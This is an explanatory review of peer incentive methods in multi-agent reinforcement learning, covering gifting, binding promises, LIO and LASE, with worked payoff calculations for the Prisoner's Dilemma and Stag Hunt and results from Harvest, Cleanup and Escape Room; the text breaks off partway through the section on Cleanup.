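# Peer incentives in multi-agent reinforcement learning: agents that learn to reward or penalize each other

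## What problem do peer incentives address?

Peer incentivization methods let agents add to or subtract from each other's rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use these methods mostly in games where agents that each learn for themselves settle into behaviour that leaves the whole group worse off.

Peer incentives drop an assumption that multi-agent reinforcement learning took from work on single agents. In that work, as Lupu and Precup (2020) point out in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is part of the environment, and an agent can only learn to collect it. This is natural with one agent, but with several it rules out gifts, negotiation and trade, which are a large part of how people get each other to cooperate.

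### How the agents learn

The standard model is the Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, every agent chooses an action from what it can observe, and the combined choice determines the next state (perhaps with some randomness) and a separate reward for each agent. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing: a probability for each action given its observations, usually computed by a neural network. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, with a discount factor γ, typically just below 1, that shrinks the later ones:

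G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a policy-gradient method, an agent plays the game, measures the return G, and shifts its network's parameters to make actions with better-than-usual returns more likely. The shift is proportional to (G − b) ∇ log π(a | o), where π(a | o) is the policy's probability of taking action a after observation o, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the usual return.

In the simplest multi-agent setup, every agent runs this procedure on its own reward. As Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, each agent treats the others as part of the environment, so it experiences their learning only as changes in that environment. Such an agent is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own reward without modeling how the others learn.

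### Greed, fear and mutual defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which individual incentives work against cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a social dilemma when T > R > P > S. This ordering gives each player two motives to defect, which are greed, because defecting against a cooperator gains T − R, and fear, because defecting against a defector avoids a loss of P − S.

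The usual numbers are R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Each cell gives the row player's reward first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Greed and fear both equal 1 in the matrix above. Leibo and colleagues define social dilemmas more broadly, so either motive is enough. Chicken has only greed, because mutual defection gives the lowest payoff. In Stag Hunt, players gain nothing by betraying a cooperator, but fear remains because cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting too. The definition also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The matrix meets this condition, since 2R = −2 and T + S = −3.

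Two naive learners end at mutual defection because defecting earns each of them more, however likely the other is to cooperate. If the co-player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns −p − 3(1 − p) = 2p − 3 on average and defecting earns −2(1 − p) = 2p − 2. Cooperating therefore earns 1 less for any p, so every update lowers both agents' probability of cooperating, from any starting point, until both defect and each receives −2. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) derive the same difference in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* for agents that do not condition on earlier rounds.

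Naive learners mostly fail to learn cooperative strategies in the repeated game, even though repetition lets a player answer defection with defection. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. It earns −1 per round against itself and is an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players care enough about the future. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of naive learners with a memory of the previous round. The learners' average reward at the end was −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for permanent defection. A better optimizer would not obviously help. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note that the refinements in modern algorithms reduce noise in the updates but still push each agent towards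 its own return, which is the wrong target for the group in a social dilemma.

### Three games that unfold over time

In most real dilemmas, cooperation is a pattern of behavior rather than the single choice it is in a matrix game, and each agent has to learn it gradually while the others are learning too. Three environments that resemble video games have become the usual test beds.

In Harvest, agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. If the agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by picking quickly, even though the group would do better if everyone held back.

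In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents keep clearing waste from a separate body of water, but they get no reward for clearing it. An agent that stays in the field therefore does better than one that cleans, but if every agent stays, no apples grow.

In the Coin game, two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up. An agent loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. If both grab every coin they can reach, each averages zero points.

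Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Cleanup comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Foerster and colleagues credit the Coin game to Lerer and Peysakhovich.

Such a game has no table of four payoffs to check, so it takes some work to show that it is a dilemma. Hughes and colleagues compared what a cooperator and a defector earn as the number of other cooperators in a group of five varies. A game has fear if the defector earns more when few others cooperate, and greed if the defector earns more when many do. To get agents that reliably cooperated or defected, they stopped some agents in Harvest from picking where apples were sparse and removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup. Both games turned out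 to be dilemmas. One difference that matters for incentives is that a cooperator in Cleanup has to do something that lowers its own reward, while a cooperator in Harvest has to refrain from something that would raise it.

Perolat and colleagues' run of Harvest shows the problem. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Once they became good at picking, the stock collapsed in every episode, and at the low point they were collecting less than half of what they had collected at the start, when they moved at random. Their collection eventually recovered to slightly above its early level, but this came from the agents' use of a beam that removed whoever it hit for 25 steps, rather than from restraint in picking. They learned to fire it more and more often, so fewer of them were picking at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned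 policies were much less sustainable.

### What an incentive changes

Peer incentives add one term. Yang and colleagues write it for each agent and each step as:

total reward = environment reward + sum of the incentives received from all co-players

Each agent can keep the same learning procedure but learn from the sum of its environment reward and the incentives it receives. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses the same sum with a planner, a central agent that hands out all the incentives. Social welfare, the usual measure of success, counts only environment rewards. Otherwise, agents could raise the group's measured welfare by sending each other rewards, even while the apples they collect ran out.

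Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives a reward *a* from its co-player when it cooperates and *b* when it defects. Yang and colleagues show that the constant −1 in the agent's update then becomes *a* − *b* − 1, so the agent learns to cooperate exactly when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1. Rewarding both actions equally has no effect, however large the rewards. A penalty for defecting, which is a negative *b*, works as well as an equally large reward for cooperating.

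The recipient's update is the same wherever the incentive came from, but the source matters a good deal for everyone else. There are three ways to account for the incentive.

An incentive can transfer reward from one agent to another. In Lupu and Precup's zero-sum version of gifting, an agent that sends a gift worth g immediately loses g, so the group's total reward stays the same. Baumann and colleagues test a similar restriction on their planner, whose rewards and penalties must add up to zero, so it can only redistribute reward.

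The reward an agent gives can be *created from nothing*. Lupu and Precup also gave agents a budget of 40 per episode that they could use only for gifts, so giving did not reduce their own reward. In another version, the budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected. In both versions, each gift adds to the total reward. They warn that with a large enough budget, gifts could draw the whole system away from the task the environment rewards.

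Or it can *destroy value*. Players in Hughes and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup can fine each other with a punishment beam, and a fine takes reward from one agent without giving it to another. In some of the experiments with people that inspired Harvest, participants had to pay a fee to impose a fine, so both sides lost. (Perolat and colleagues' removal beam is a borderline case. It changes nobody's reward directly; the target loses the chance to pick apples, and the shooter loses the time spent aiming.)

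Not every method fits neatly into one of these. Yang and colleagues penalize an agent for giving incentives, but only in the objective that trains the incentives, not in the reward from which the agent learns its ordinary actions.

### A promise to pay

Take the matrix above and let each player promise to pay the other x if the other cooperates. Suppose that the promises are binding and that each payment is a transfer. The game becomes:

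| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3 + x, −x |
| **Defect** | −x, −3 + x | −2, −2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns −x. Against a defector, cooperating earns −3 + x and defecting earns −2. The advantage of cooperating is x − 1 in both cases, so when x exceeds 1, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the co-player does. The amount a player gives depends only on the co-player's action, so it doesn't affect which of the player's own actions is better. If both cooperate, each gives the other x, so both end up with −1, as in the original game.

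With x = 1.5, a lone defector earns −1.5 instead of 0, and a lone cooperator earns −1.5 instead of −3. The promise removes both the greed and the fear. In general, x must exceed the larger of T − R and P − S, so the right promise depends on the scale of the rewards. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same, but a promise of 1.5 is too small to remove either one. Altmann and colleagues regard this sensitivity as the main weakness of most existing methods.

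If the 1.5 reward were not deducted from the giver's total, two cooperators would each record 0.5, although the game itself still gave them −1. If the players instead used binding fines of 1.5 for defection, two cooperators would again end at −1, because neither would be fined. But two agents that were still learning, and still defecting, would each get −3.5 until they changed. The total reward lost to incentives can therefore depend heavily on how long the agents take to learn.

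Both players must also make the promise for the payments to cancel. If only one player promises 1.5, the other cooperates and the promiser defects, so each ends at −1.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, but their joint total is −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate, and the promiser actually pays the other player in every round.

This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the promises are binding. A player that collected 1.5 for cooperating and then withheld the 1.5 it had promised would finish at 0.5, the best possible result, and nothing in the game prevents this. An agent that learned never to expect payment would again have the original −1 in its update. Whether self-interested agents would make such promises at all is a further question.

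### The forms that incentives take

The methods differ mainly in who decides on an incentive, and when. In the simplest, giving a reward is an *action*. Lupu and Precup's agents can fire a "gifting beam" that splits a reward of 1 among the agents in range, and they learn when to fire it through ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues give each agent a second network, separate from the one that chooses its actions. This network, called an *incentive function*, takes in what the agent observes and what its co-players have just done, and outputs a reward for each co-player.

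A *protocol* leaves the agents less to decide because the designer fixes the rules of exchange in advance. In some protocols, agents pass tokens of a set value. In the protocol by Altmann and colleagues, an agent reports its reward to its neighbours when a step went at least as well as it expected. The neighbours' replies are computed from the difference between their average rewards and the agent's own, and they adjust what both sides learn from. A *market* lets agents reach agreements with each other, so that an incentive is one side of a deal. The last form is the *penalty*, which may be a fine from a single co-player or a public sanction based on what the group knows about its members' behaviour.

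## Do ordinary learners use an action that gives reward away?

The simplest test of whether agents will give each other reward is to add a giving action to an existing game and let them learn as usual. Lupu and Precup did this in Harvest. Their agents had no model of the others, no way to communicate and no rule about when to give, so they could only have learned to give through ordinary reinforcement learning.

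### Gifting in Harvest

Ten agents, each with its own deep Q-network, shared the apples. The network estimates the return that follows each action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it acts at random to explore. The value of ε started at 1 and fell steadily during training.

Each agent could fire a tagging beam, which was the original game's removal beam, and a gifting beam with the same range. The gifting beam gave a reward of 1, the value of one apple. Lupu and Precup compared the three gifting rules described earlier. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent lost whatever it gave but could give as often as it liked. Under the other two rules, giving did not reduce an agent's own reward, but the agent could give only until its budget ran out. The budget was either fixed for each episode or replenishable, starting at zero and growing as the agent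 picked apples.

The gifts agents received did not add to their budgets. The fixed budget is modelled on government subsidies, and the replenishable one on settings where individuals gain influence as they gain possessions.

For about the first 1,000 episodes, all groups did about equally well. Then the agents without gifting, and those with either kind of budget, went through the usual collapse from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500. The zero-sum group dipped slightly and recovered almost at once. It reached its best performance around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

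Gifts counted toward the measured return, but they cannot explain the advantage, because zero-sum gifts cancel out across the group. The advantage was temporary, as the other groups eventually recovered to a similar level, with the same number of agents in play at a time and the same equality between agents. The evidence is also fairly limited, since the curves average four settings of the learning parameters, each evaluated over ten episodes.

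### Were the agents rewarding restraint?

Gifting fell towards zero under all three rules, which suggests that the agents were not rewarding each other for leaving apples on the trees. It stayed slightly above zero in the budget groups only because agents with an empty budget sometimes used the gift action to wait.

Lupu and Precup attribute much of the benefit to tagging. Early in training, agents act mostly at random, so they often fire the gifting beam by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an agent that does this loses 1 reward whenever another agent is in range. It can avoid the loss by first removing the agents in front of it, which gives it a reason to learn tagging long before apples become scarce. When the apple stock starts to fall, the zero-sum agents already know how to remove competitors and only have to do it more often.

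The firing rates support this. For most of the period when the other groups were collapsing, the zero-sum agents fired the tagging beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifting but kept more competitors out of play, so they must have been aiming better.

Lupu and Precup also looked for restraint directly by rerunning the networks saved during training with both beams disabled, without retraining. Every group eventually picked too greedily, but between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 the zero-sum agents did so less, sometimes leaving isolated apples alone. Gifts may have encouraged this restraint, as Lupu and Precup think, but these agents had also trained with fewer active competitors, which could itself have made them slower to grab every apple.

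Testing a beam that subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and gives nobody anything would help to separate these explanations. If that group had also avoided the collapse, the gifts would have been irrelevant. None of the three rules comes close to this condition, because the budget rules remove the shooter's loss and keep the gift. Gifts without that loss did not prevent the collapse.

Reciprocity was unlikely in this setup anyway. Lupu and Precup cite two conditions for it from evolutionary biology: agents need many opportunities to help each other and some way to identify cheats, who accept help and never return it. Harvest easily meets the first condition but not the second, because the agents all look alike and an agent cannot favour those that have been generous to it.

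### Why a gift never pays in a one-shot game

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), Wang, Beliaev and colleagues worked out what zero-sum gifts can do when agents play a game only once. Each of N players chooses an ordinary action and, at the same time, a gift gᵢ of zero or more, which the other players share equally. Gifts change player i's payoff by:

σᵢ = −gᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) × (sum of the other players' gifts)

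These changes add up to zero across the players. If a player keeps its ordinary action but gives nothing, it still receives the same gifts, because the others have already chosen, and it saves gᵢ. Giving nothing is therefore better by exactly gᵢ, whatever the others do. In game theory terms, every positive gift is *strictly dominated*.

It follows that no player gives anything in a pure equilibrium, which is a combination of definite choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The pure equilibria of the game with gifts are therefore the same as those of the original game, with every gift set to zero. A player that could not gain by changing its action in the original game still cannot gain by changing its action, its gift or both, and any deviation that was profitable in the original game is still profitable.

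This result means that gifts do not resolve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The game's only equilibrium is mutual defection, so when players can also give gifts, the only equilibrium is that both defect and neither gives. Binding promises can remove the dilemma because the payment depends on what the co-player does. A gift chosen at the same moment as the action cannot depend on the co-player's choice, so the co-player receives it either way and has no more reason to cooperate than before.

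### The Stag Hunt

Gifts have more room to work in a game that already has a good equilibrium which learners tend to miss. In Wang and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, two players choose between hunting a stag together and foraging for mushrooms:

| | Co-player hunts | Co-player forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | r, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, r | 1, 1 |

The payoff for hunting alone, r, is −2 in the low-risk version, −6 in the medium-risk one and −10 in the high-risk one. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging. Hunting together gives twice the reward of foraging, but a player who forages avoids the risk of hunting alone.

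If the co-player hunts with probability p, hunting earns 2p + r(1 − p) on average and foraging earns 1. Hunting is better only if p exceeds (1 − r)/(2 − r), which is 75% at low risk, 87.5% at medium risk and about 92% at high risk. Two learners that start undecided will therefore usually end up foraging.

An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. Wang and colleagues measured these basins for agents with four options: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. They assumed that each agent follows the exact gradient of its own expected payoff, then started the agents from a grid of policies and recorded where they ended up. At medium risk, a gift of 10 enlarged the basin of mutual hunting. Gifts enlarged it at all three levels of risk, and larger gifts had a greater effect.

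Wang and colleagues explain this as a reduction in risk: a gift compensates the co-player for the danger of hunting alone, so it becomes more willing to hunt. Their own equations do not support this explanation, at least for exact gradients. In their model, each option k has an adjustable preference, which the agent converts into a probability πₖ. The preference changes at the rate

πₖ × (Qₖ − V)

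where Qₖ is the option's expected payoff and V is the agent's average payoff over all four options. An expected gift from the co-player adds the same amount to Qₖ and to V, so it cancels out. Receiving gifts has no effect on what an agent learns.

The effect must come from the reward the giver loses. Suppose that two agents at medium risk each hunt 70% of the time and attach a gift of 10 to half of their choices, whether they hunt or forage. Hunting earns −0.4 before gifts and foraging earns 1, so without gifting, both agents would drift towards foraging. Giving lowers V to −4.98 (leaving out gifts received), and both plain hunting and plain foraging, without a gift, earn more than that. The preference for plain hunting rises at a rate of 0.35 × 4.58 = 1.60, while that for plain foraging rises at 0.15 × 5.98 = 0.90. The preference for plain hunting rises faster because the agents choose it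 more often, even though it earns less. If the agents keep following these updates, they stop giving and both end up hunting.

An action that just destroyed 10 units of the agent's own reward would produce exactly the same updates. The larger basin is therefore real, but it is not evidence that the agents were persuading each other to take a risk.

### What the trained agents did

Wang and colleagues also trained agents with deep Q-networks, which learn from sampled payoffs instead of exact averages. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 runs, each from a random start, that reached the best equilibrium for the group.

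| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeated Stag Hunt, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where the risk was high. At low risk it may have done slight harm, but the difference of 3.4 percentage points is a little under two standard errors and could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder and that uncertainty about the co-player favours foraging.

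Even in the best of these results, nearly four runs in five ended in the worse equilibrium. The gain also shrank as the group grew, to 2.3 percentage points with four players.

The gift in these runs was 10, while the payoffs were 1 and 2, so an agent that gives once loses five times what it could earn from a successful hunt. When Wang and colleagues varied the gift, they found that it had to grow in proportion to the risk to help. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how bad failure is before choosing the size of the gift. Altmann and colleagues complain that researchers have often reused an incentive of 1 from one method to the next without asking whether it suits the game.

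The size of the gift may be one reason a more recent test turned out worse. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested gifts of 1 in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. The agents were Q-learners in which a simulated quantum circuit replaced the neural network. Each pair played 50 rounds per episode for 2,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each setting 15 times.

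In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifting soon stopped giving and settled on mutual defection, as did agents that could not give. In a low-risk Stag Hunt, they did not learn to hunt even after the co-player had hunted. In Chicken, one agent came to exploit the other almost completely. Agents with a free gifting budget of 10 per episode did somewhat better, cooperating for brief periods in the Prisoner's Dilemma and improving late in Chicken.

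Lupu and Precup found the reverse: gifts helped only when the giver lost reward by giving. The two results are compatible if that loss mattered in Harvest mainly because it taught agents to tag, since a matrix game has no tagging. But the quantum agents are a weak basis for general conclusions, because in Harvest, without any gifting, the same kind of agent did worse than an ordinary neural network and spent much of its training scoring below random play.

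### Repeated play and reciprocity

The proof that giving a gift never benefits the giver covers only one-shot games. In repeated games, a gift can influence what the co-player does later, and an agent could make its cooperation depend on receiving one. Wang and colleagues note that this can create new equilibria. They tested a ten-round Stag Hunt in which each agent saw the other's latest action, but they treat the result as preliminary and do not establish whether the agents learned such strategies.

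Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, using a three-player game in which the gifts are chips rather than rewards. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour and, on its turn, must either give one to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie for first place share a payoff of 1. If everyone throws chips away, all three tie and get 1/3 each. Two players that exchange chips can beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting a chip and giving nothing back.

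Three independent learners soon stopped giving and ended in the three-way tie. The researchers then replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever the first learner did. With this partner, the first learner learned to give, and the pair won together.

The learners could learn to give when a return gift was certain, but in the first experiment they had no reliable partner at the start and their training did not produce one. Anonymity does not explain why reciprocity failed to develop, because each chip keeps its giver's colour and the players could have used it to identify cheats.

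*History Matters* (2026) reports a more favourable result with money transfers. Two independent Q-learners took turns deciding whether to help each other. Both refused after 5,000 episodes without transfers, but both helped when they had what the paper calls a money trading mechanism. This setting is much easier than Harvest because each learner has only one partner, turns strictly alternate, and there is a single decision to learn.

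### Giving that costs nothing

Self-interest explains why agents stop giving when it lowers their own reward, but not why they sometimes stop when they lose nothing by giving. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world where the gift is a key. Each of two agents gets a small reward for unlocking its own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors are opened. There is only one key, so the first agent to use it has to drop it so the other can use it. The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, since it has no further use for it.

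The researchers tried a wide range of learning algorithms, including several that others had designed for cooperative teams. At first, they all earned the shared reward less often than agents acting at random, and most of the team algorithms also dropped the key less often. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help.

The difficulty is *credit assignment*, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. An agent that drops the key is rewarded only if the other agent finds it, has learned what to do with it and reaches its own door, so until then dropping the key looks useless. When Malenfant and Richards also told each agent its own last action, simple policy-gradient agents began to succeed, though unreliably. The team algorithms they tested with this information still failed.

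Lupu and Precup's budget agents faced a similar problem. Firing the gifting beam did not change their own immediate reward, so they got no immediate signal about whether another agent was in range. Any benefit would have come much later, through a change in what another agent had learned.

### Calculating whom to pay

Since learners rarely discover useful giving on their own, a designer can build the decision to give into the agent. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LASE. At each step, an agent gives each co-player a fraction of its reward that depends on how much that co-player has just helped it. The gifts are zero-sum, so the agent loses the reward it gives away.

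To calculate the fraction, agent i estimates the value to itself, Q, of what everyone just did. It then works out a baseline, which is the value it would have expected given the range of things co-player j might have done instead, with everyone else's actions unchanged. The fraction is:

wᵢⱼ = (Q − baseline) / [(N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)]

The highest and lowest values are those that j's possible actions could have produced. If the result is negative, j gets nothing. The baseline requires predicting j's behaviour, so each agent trains one network to reconstruct what j can probably see and another to predict what an agent would do on seeing it. Kong and colleagues call this a computational model of empathy.

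Suppose there are two agents, i and j, and i expects a value of 10 if j cooperates and 4 if j defects. If i considers the two equally likely, the baseline is 7. Cooperation then earns j a fraction (10 − 7)/6, or half, of i's reward, and defection earns it nothing. But if i is already 90% sure that j will cooperate, the baseline rises to 9.4 and j's share for cooperating falls to a tenth. An agent therefore gives less reward for cooperation the more it expects it, and gives none to a completely predictable cooperator. This may be why two LASE agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settled at cooperating about 93% of the time instead of always.

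Kong and colleagues also tested the method in four larger games. It came close to the highest possible total reward in grid-world versions of the Stag Hunt and of the Snowdrift game, in which clearing snow benefits everyone but carries a penalty for whoever does it. In the Coin game and Cleanup, its agents avoided general defection but earned less than agents trained directly to maximize the group's reward. The method outperformed learned incentive functions in all four games.

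In one Cleanup run, one of the four agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples. The others gave it more reward than they gave anyone else, which narrowed the gap in rewards. Kong and colleagues measured equality at about 0.80 for LASE and about 0.50 for the agents trained on the group's reward, where 1 is perfect equality.

The formula fixes how much each agent gives, so these agents cannot learn to stop giving as Lupu and Precup's did. The results show what well-aimed gifts can achieve and how recipients respond to them, but not whether a self-interested agent would choose to send them. Kong and colleagues placed one LASE agent in Cleanup with three ordinary learners that had no gifting rule. A group of four ordinary learners earns almost nothing in this game. With the LASE agent present, one of the three learned to clean, and the other two and the LASE agent collected apples. When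 they replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximize the group's reward, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing.

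## How can an agent learn which incentives will change a co-player?

An incentive works by changing what a co-player learns, so its effect is delayed. The recipient has to receive the reward, finish the episode and update its policy, usually many times, before it behaves differently. If the giver is an ordinary learner, its return counts only the rewards within one episode, so it includes what the giver gave up to provide the incentive but misses most of the benefit from the recipient's changed behavior.

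Yang and colleagues designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) to account for this delay. A LIO agent calculates how each reward it gives changes the recipient's next update, and how the updated recipient then affects the LIO agent's own environment reward, instead of trying out rewards and waiting to see whether they help.

### How LIO works

A LIO agent trains its policy on its total reward, including the incentives it receives. A separate network, the incentive function, sets rewards for its co-players. The agent trains this network only on its environment reward, minus a penalty for giving rewards.

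One round of training goes like this:

1. All agents play an episode with their current policies, and their incentive functions reward the others at each step.
2. Each agent j updates its policy parameters from θʲ to θ̂ʲ with an ordinary policy gradient: θ̂ʲ = θʲ + β Σₜ ∇ log πʲ(aₜ | oₜ) Gₜ. Here β is the learning rate, and the return Gₜ includes the incentives that j received.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
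4. Each agent i adjusts the parameters η of its incentive function to increase its objective, J.
5. The updated policies and incentive functions become the starting point for the next round.

The objective combines results from both episodes:

J = (i's environment return in the second episode) − α × (total incentives i gave in the first)

The cost coefficient α sets how heavily giving counts against the giver. Both sums use the usual discount factor.

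To find out how J depends on η, the agent applies the chain rule through each recipient's update. Leaving out the cost, the gradient is:

∂J/∂η = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ʲ/∂η)ᵀ (∂J/∂θ̂ʲ)

The factor ∂θ̂ʲ/∂η is how much j's update would have changed if i had given slightly different rewards. It follows from the formula in step 2, because Gₜ includes the incentives. The factor ∂J/∂θ̂ʲ is how much i's own return would change if j's policy changed. Agent i estimates it from the second episode with a policy gradient that pairs j's actions with i's rewards. In practice, automatic differentiation software does the whole calculation, provided that it records how j's new parameters depended on η.

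Yang and colleagues call the use of a second episode *online cross-validation*. The idea comes from methods that tune a learner's settings while it learns, by updating the learner on one batch of experience and then judging the settings on a fresh one. They also tested a version of LIO that used the same episode for both steps, with a statistical correction for the change in policy. In a two-player game, the giver earned less with this version than with a second episode, and gave out more reward than it needed to.

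### Gains and costs in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix used earlier, with one round per episode and no memory. The co-player cooperates with probability q, and the giver pays it η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. If the co-player adjusts q directly, its updated probability is:

q̂ = q + β(η_C − η_D − 1)

The giver gains 2 per unit of q̂, whether or not it cooperates. Raising η_C by 1 therefore adds β to the co-player's probability of cooperating and 2β to the giver's reward, while raising η_D by 1 subtracts the same amounts. If the giver lost nothing by giving, every update would increase the reward for cooperation and reduce the reward for defection.

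The cost depends on how often the giver has to pay. It expects to pay qη_C for cooperation in the first episode, so raising η_C by 1 costs it αq. The reward for cooperation grows only if

2β > αq

and otherwise shrinks to zero.

Suppose that β is 0.1, q is 0.5 and the giver gives a reward of 1.5 for cooperation and nothing for defection. The co-player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.55, whereas without the incentive it would fall to 0.4. The difference is worth 0.3 to the giver, but the expected reward it gives is 0.75. If that full amount is deducted from the giver's own return (α = 1), the giver does better by giving nothing, and the gradient moves it toward doing so. Giving the reward benefits the giver only if α is below 0.4.

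This result is partly due to LIO's short time horizon. The co-player remains 0.15 more likely to cooperate in the following episodes than it would otherwise have been, so after three episodes the giver has gained 0.9, more than it gave up. LIO counts only the gain from the first episode, though a small α partly compensates for this. Yang and colleagues suggest that a future version could differentiate through several of the recipient's updates instead of one.

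The balance is more delicate when the co-player's policy is a neural network. A network typically adjusts a preference and converts it into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Near either end, incentives barely move the preference, and the preference barely moves the probability. With small updates, the reward for cooperation then grows only if:

α < 2βq(1 − q)²

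This limit is 0.25β at q = 0.5, about 0.018β at q = 0.9, and about 0.0002β at q = 0.99. For any fixed α above zero, the incentive therefore starts to shrink once the co-player is almost certain to cooperate, because the giver gives up reward nearly every time but barely changes the co-player's behavior.

The limit also approaches zero as q does, so the incentive function can learn very little from a co-player that has almost stopped cooperating. This is why Yang and colleagues make every agent take random actions at some minimum rate, which falls during training but never reaches zero.

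"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" describes α, the weight on the cost of giving rewards, as a sensitive parameter. If α is too large, the cost drives the incentives to zero before either side has learned their effects. If it is zero, agents may give rewards that serve no purpose. The paper sets α to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so LIO agents gave rewards at no cost in the first game and almost none in the second, where a reward of 2 counted as a cost of 0.0002. In Escape Room, α was 1, but a separate optimizer handled the cost at a tenth of the learning rate used for the gain.

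### What the convergence proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their argument is essentially the calculation above. The gap η_C − η_D grows by a fixed amount at every update, so it eventually exceeds 1, after which both agents' probabilities of cooperating rise. The same reasoning should apply to any Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player always earns more when its co-player cooperates.

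But the proof leaves out the cost of giving incentives, the only thing that could stop the gap from growing. It also assumes that the agents follow exact gradients, have no memory of earlier rounds and can give positive or negative incentives of any size, whereas the trained agents cannot give negative ones.

The experiment relaxes some of these assumptions. Yang and colleagues trained pairs of LIO agents that remembered the previous round and estimated their gradients from play. Over 20 runs, the pairs ended close to mutual cooperation, with a joint reward near −2 per round. This suggests that the result still holds with sampling noise, memory and bounded incentives. The experiment did not test the effect of cost, because α was set to zero.

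### Escape Room

In Escape Room, N agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent that goes through the door earns 10 and ends the game. The door opens only while M other agents pull the lever, and each of them loses 1 for pulling. If too few agents pull, any agent that moves loses 1. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents, one of which pulls, and 8 with three agents, two of which pull.

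At each step, the agents commit to their moves and reveal them before anyone gives a reward. A giver can therefore reward pulling the lever and nothing else. This is the main difference from the one-shot gifts in Wang and colleagues' analysis, which a co-player received regardless of what it did.

Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best total in both versions. Some learned to pull the lever, and the agent that left through the door learned to reward them for it. The pullers received almost nothing for other actions and gave the agent at the door almost nothing, since they had no reason to reward it. One run with five agents and three pullers also reached the optimum.

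Ordinary policy-gradient agents never found the solution. They either stayed where they were or headed for the door, and their total reward was negative. When agents were given an extra action for rewarding others, with either a fixed or a chosen amount, they solved the game in some runs and failed in others. Yang and colleagues take these mixed results as strong evidence that conventional reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning incentives.

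The comparison is not quite even, however, because agents with the fixed give-reward action had whatever they gave subtracted from the reward that trained their policies, while a LIO agent's policy is trained without this deduction. Yang and colleagues justify this by arguing that only the incentive function decides what to give, so only the incentive function should be trained on the deduction. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, but some of LIO's advantage could come from leaving the deduction out of the policy's reward. Testing the ordinary agents with a smaller deduction would help to settle this.

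### Cleanup

Cleanup is a harder test because cooperating takes a long series of moves and the agents see only images. Yang and colleagues used two agents on small maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares, with 50 steps per episode and five runs. They disabled the tagging beam and fixed the agents' orientation so that an agent could clean only by standing at the river, away from the apples.

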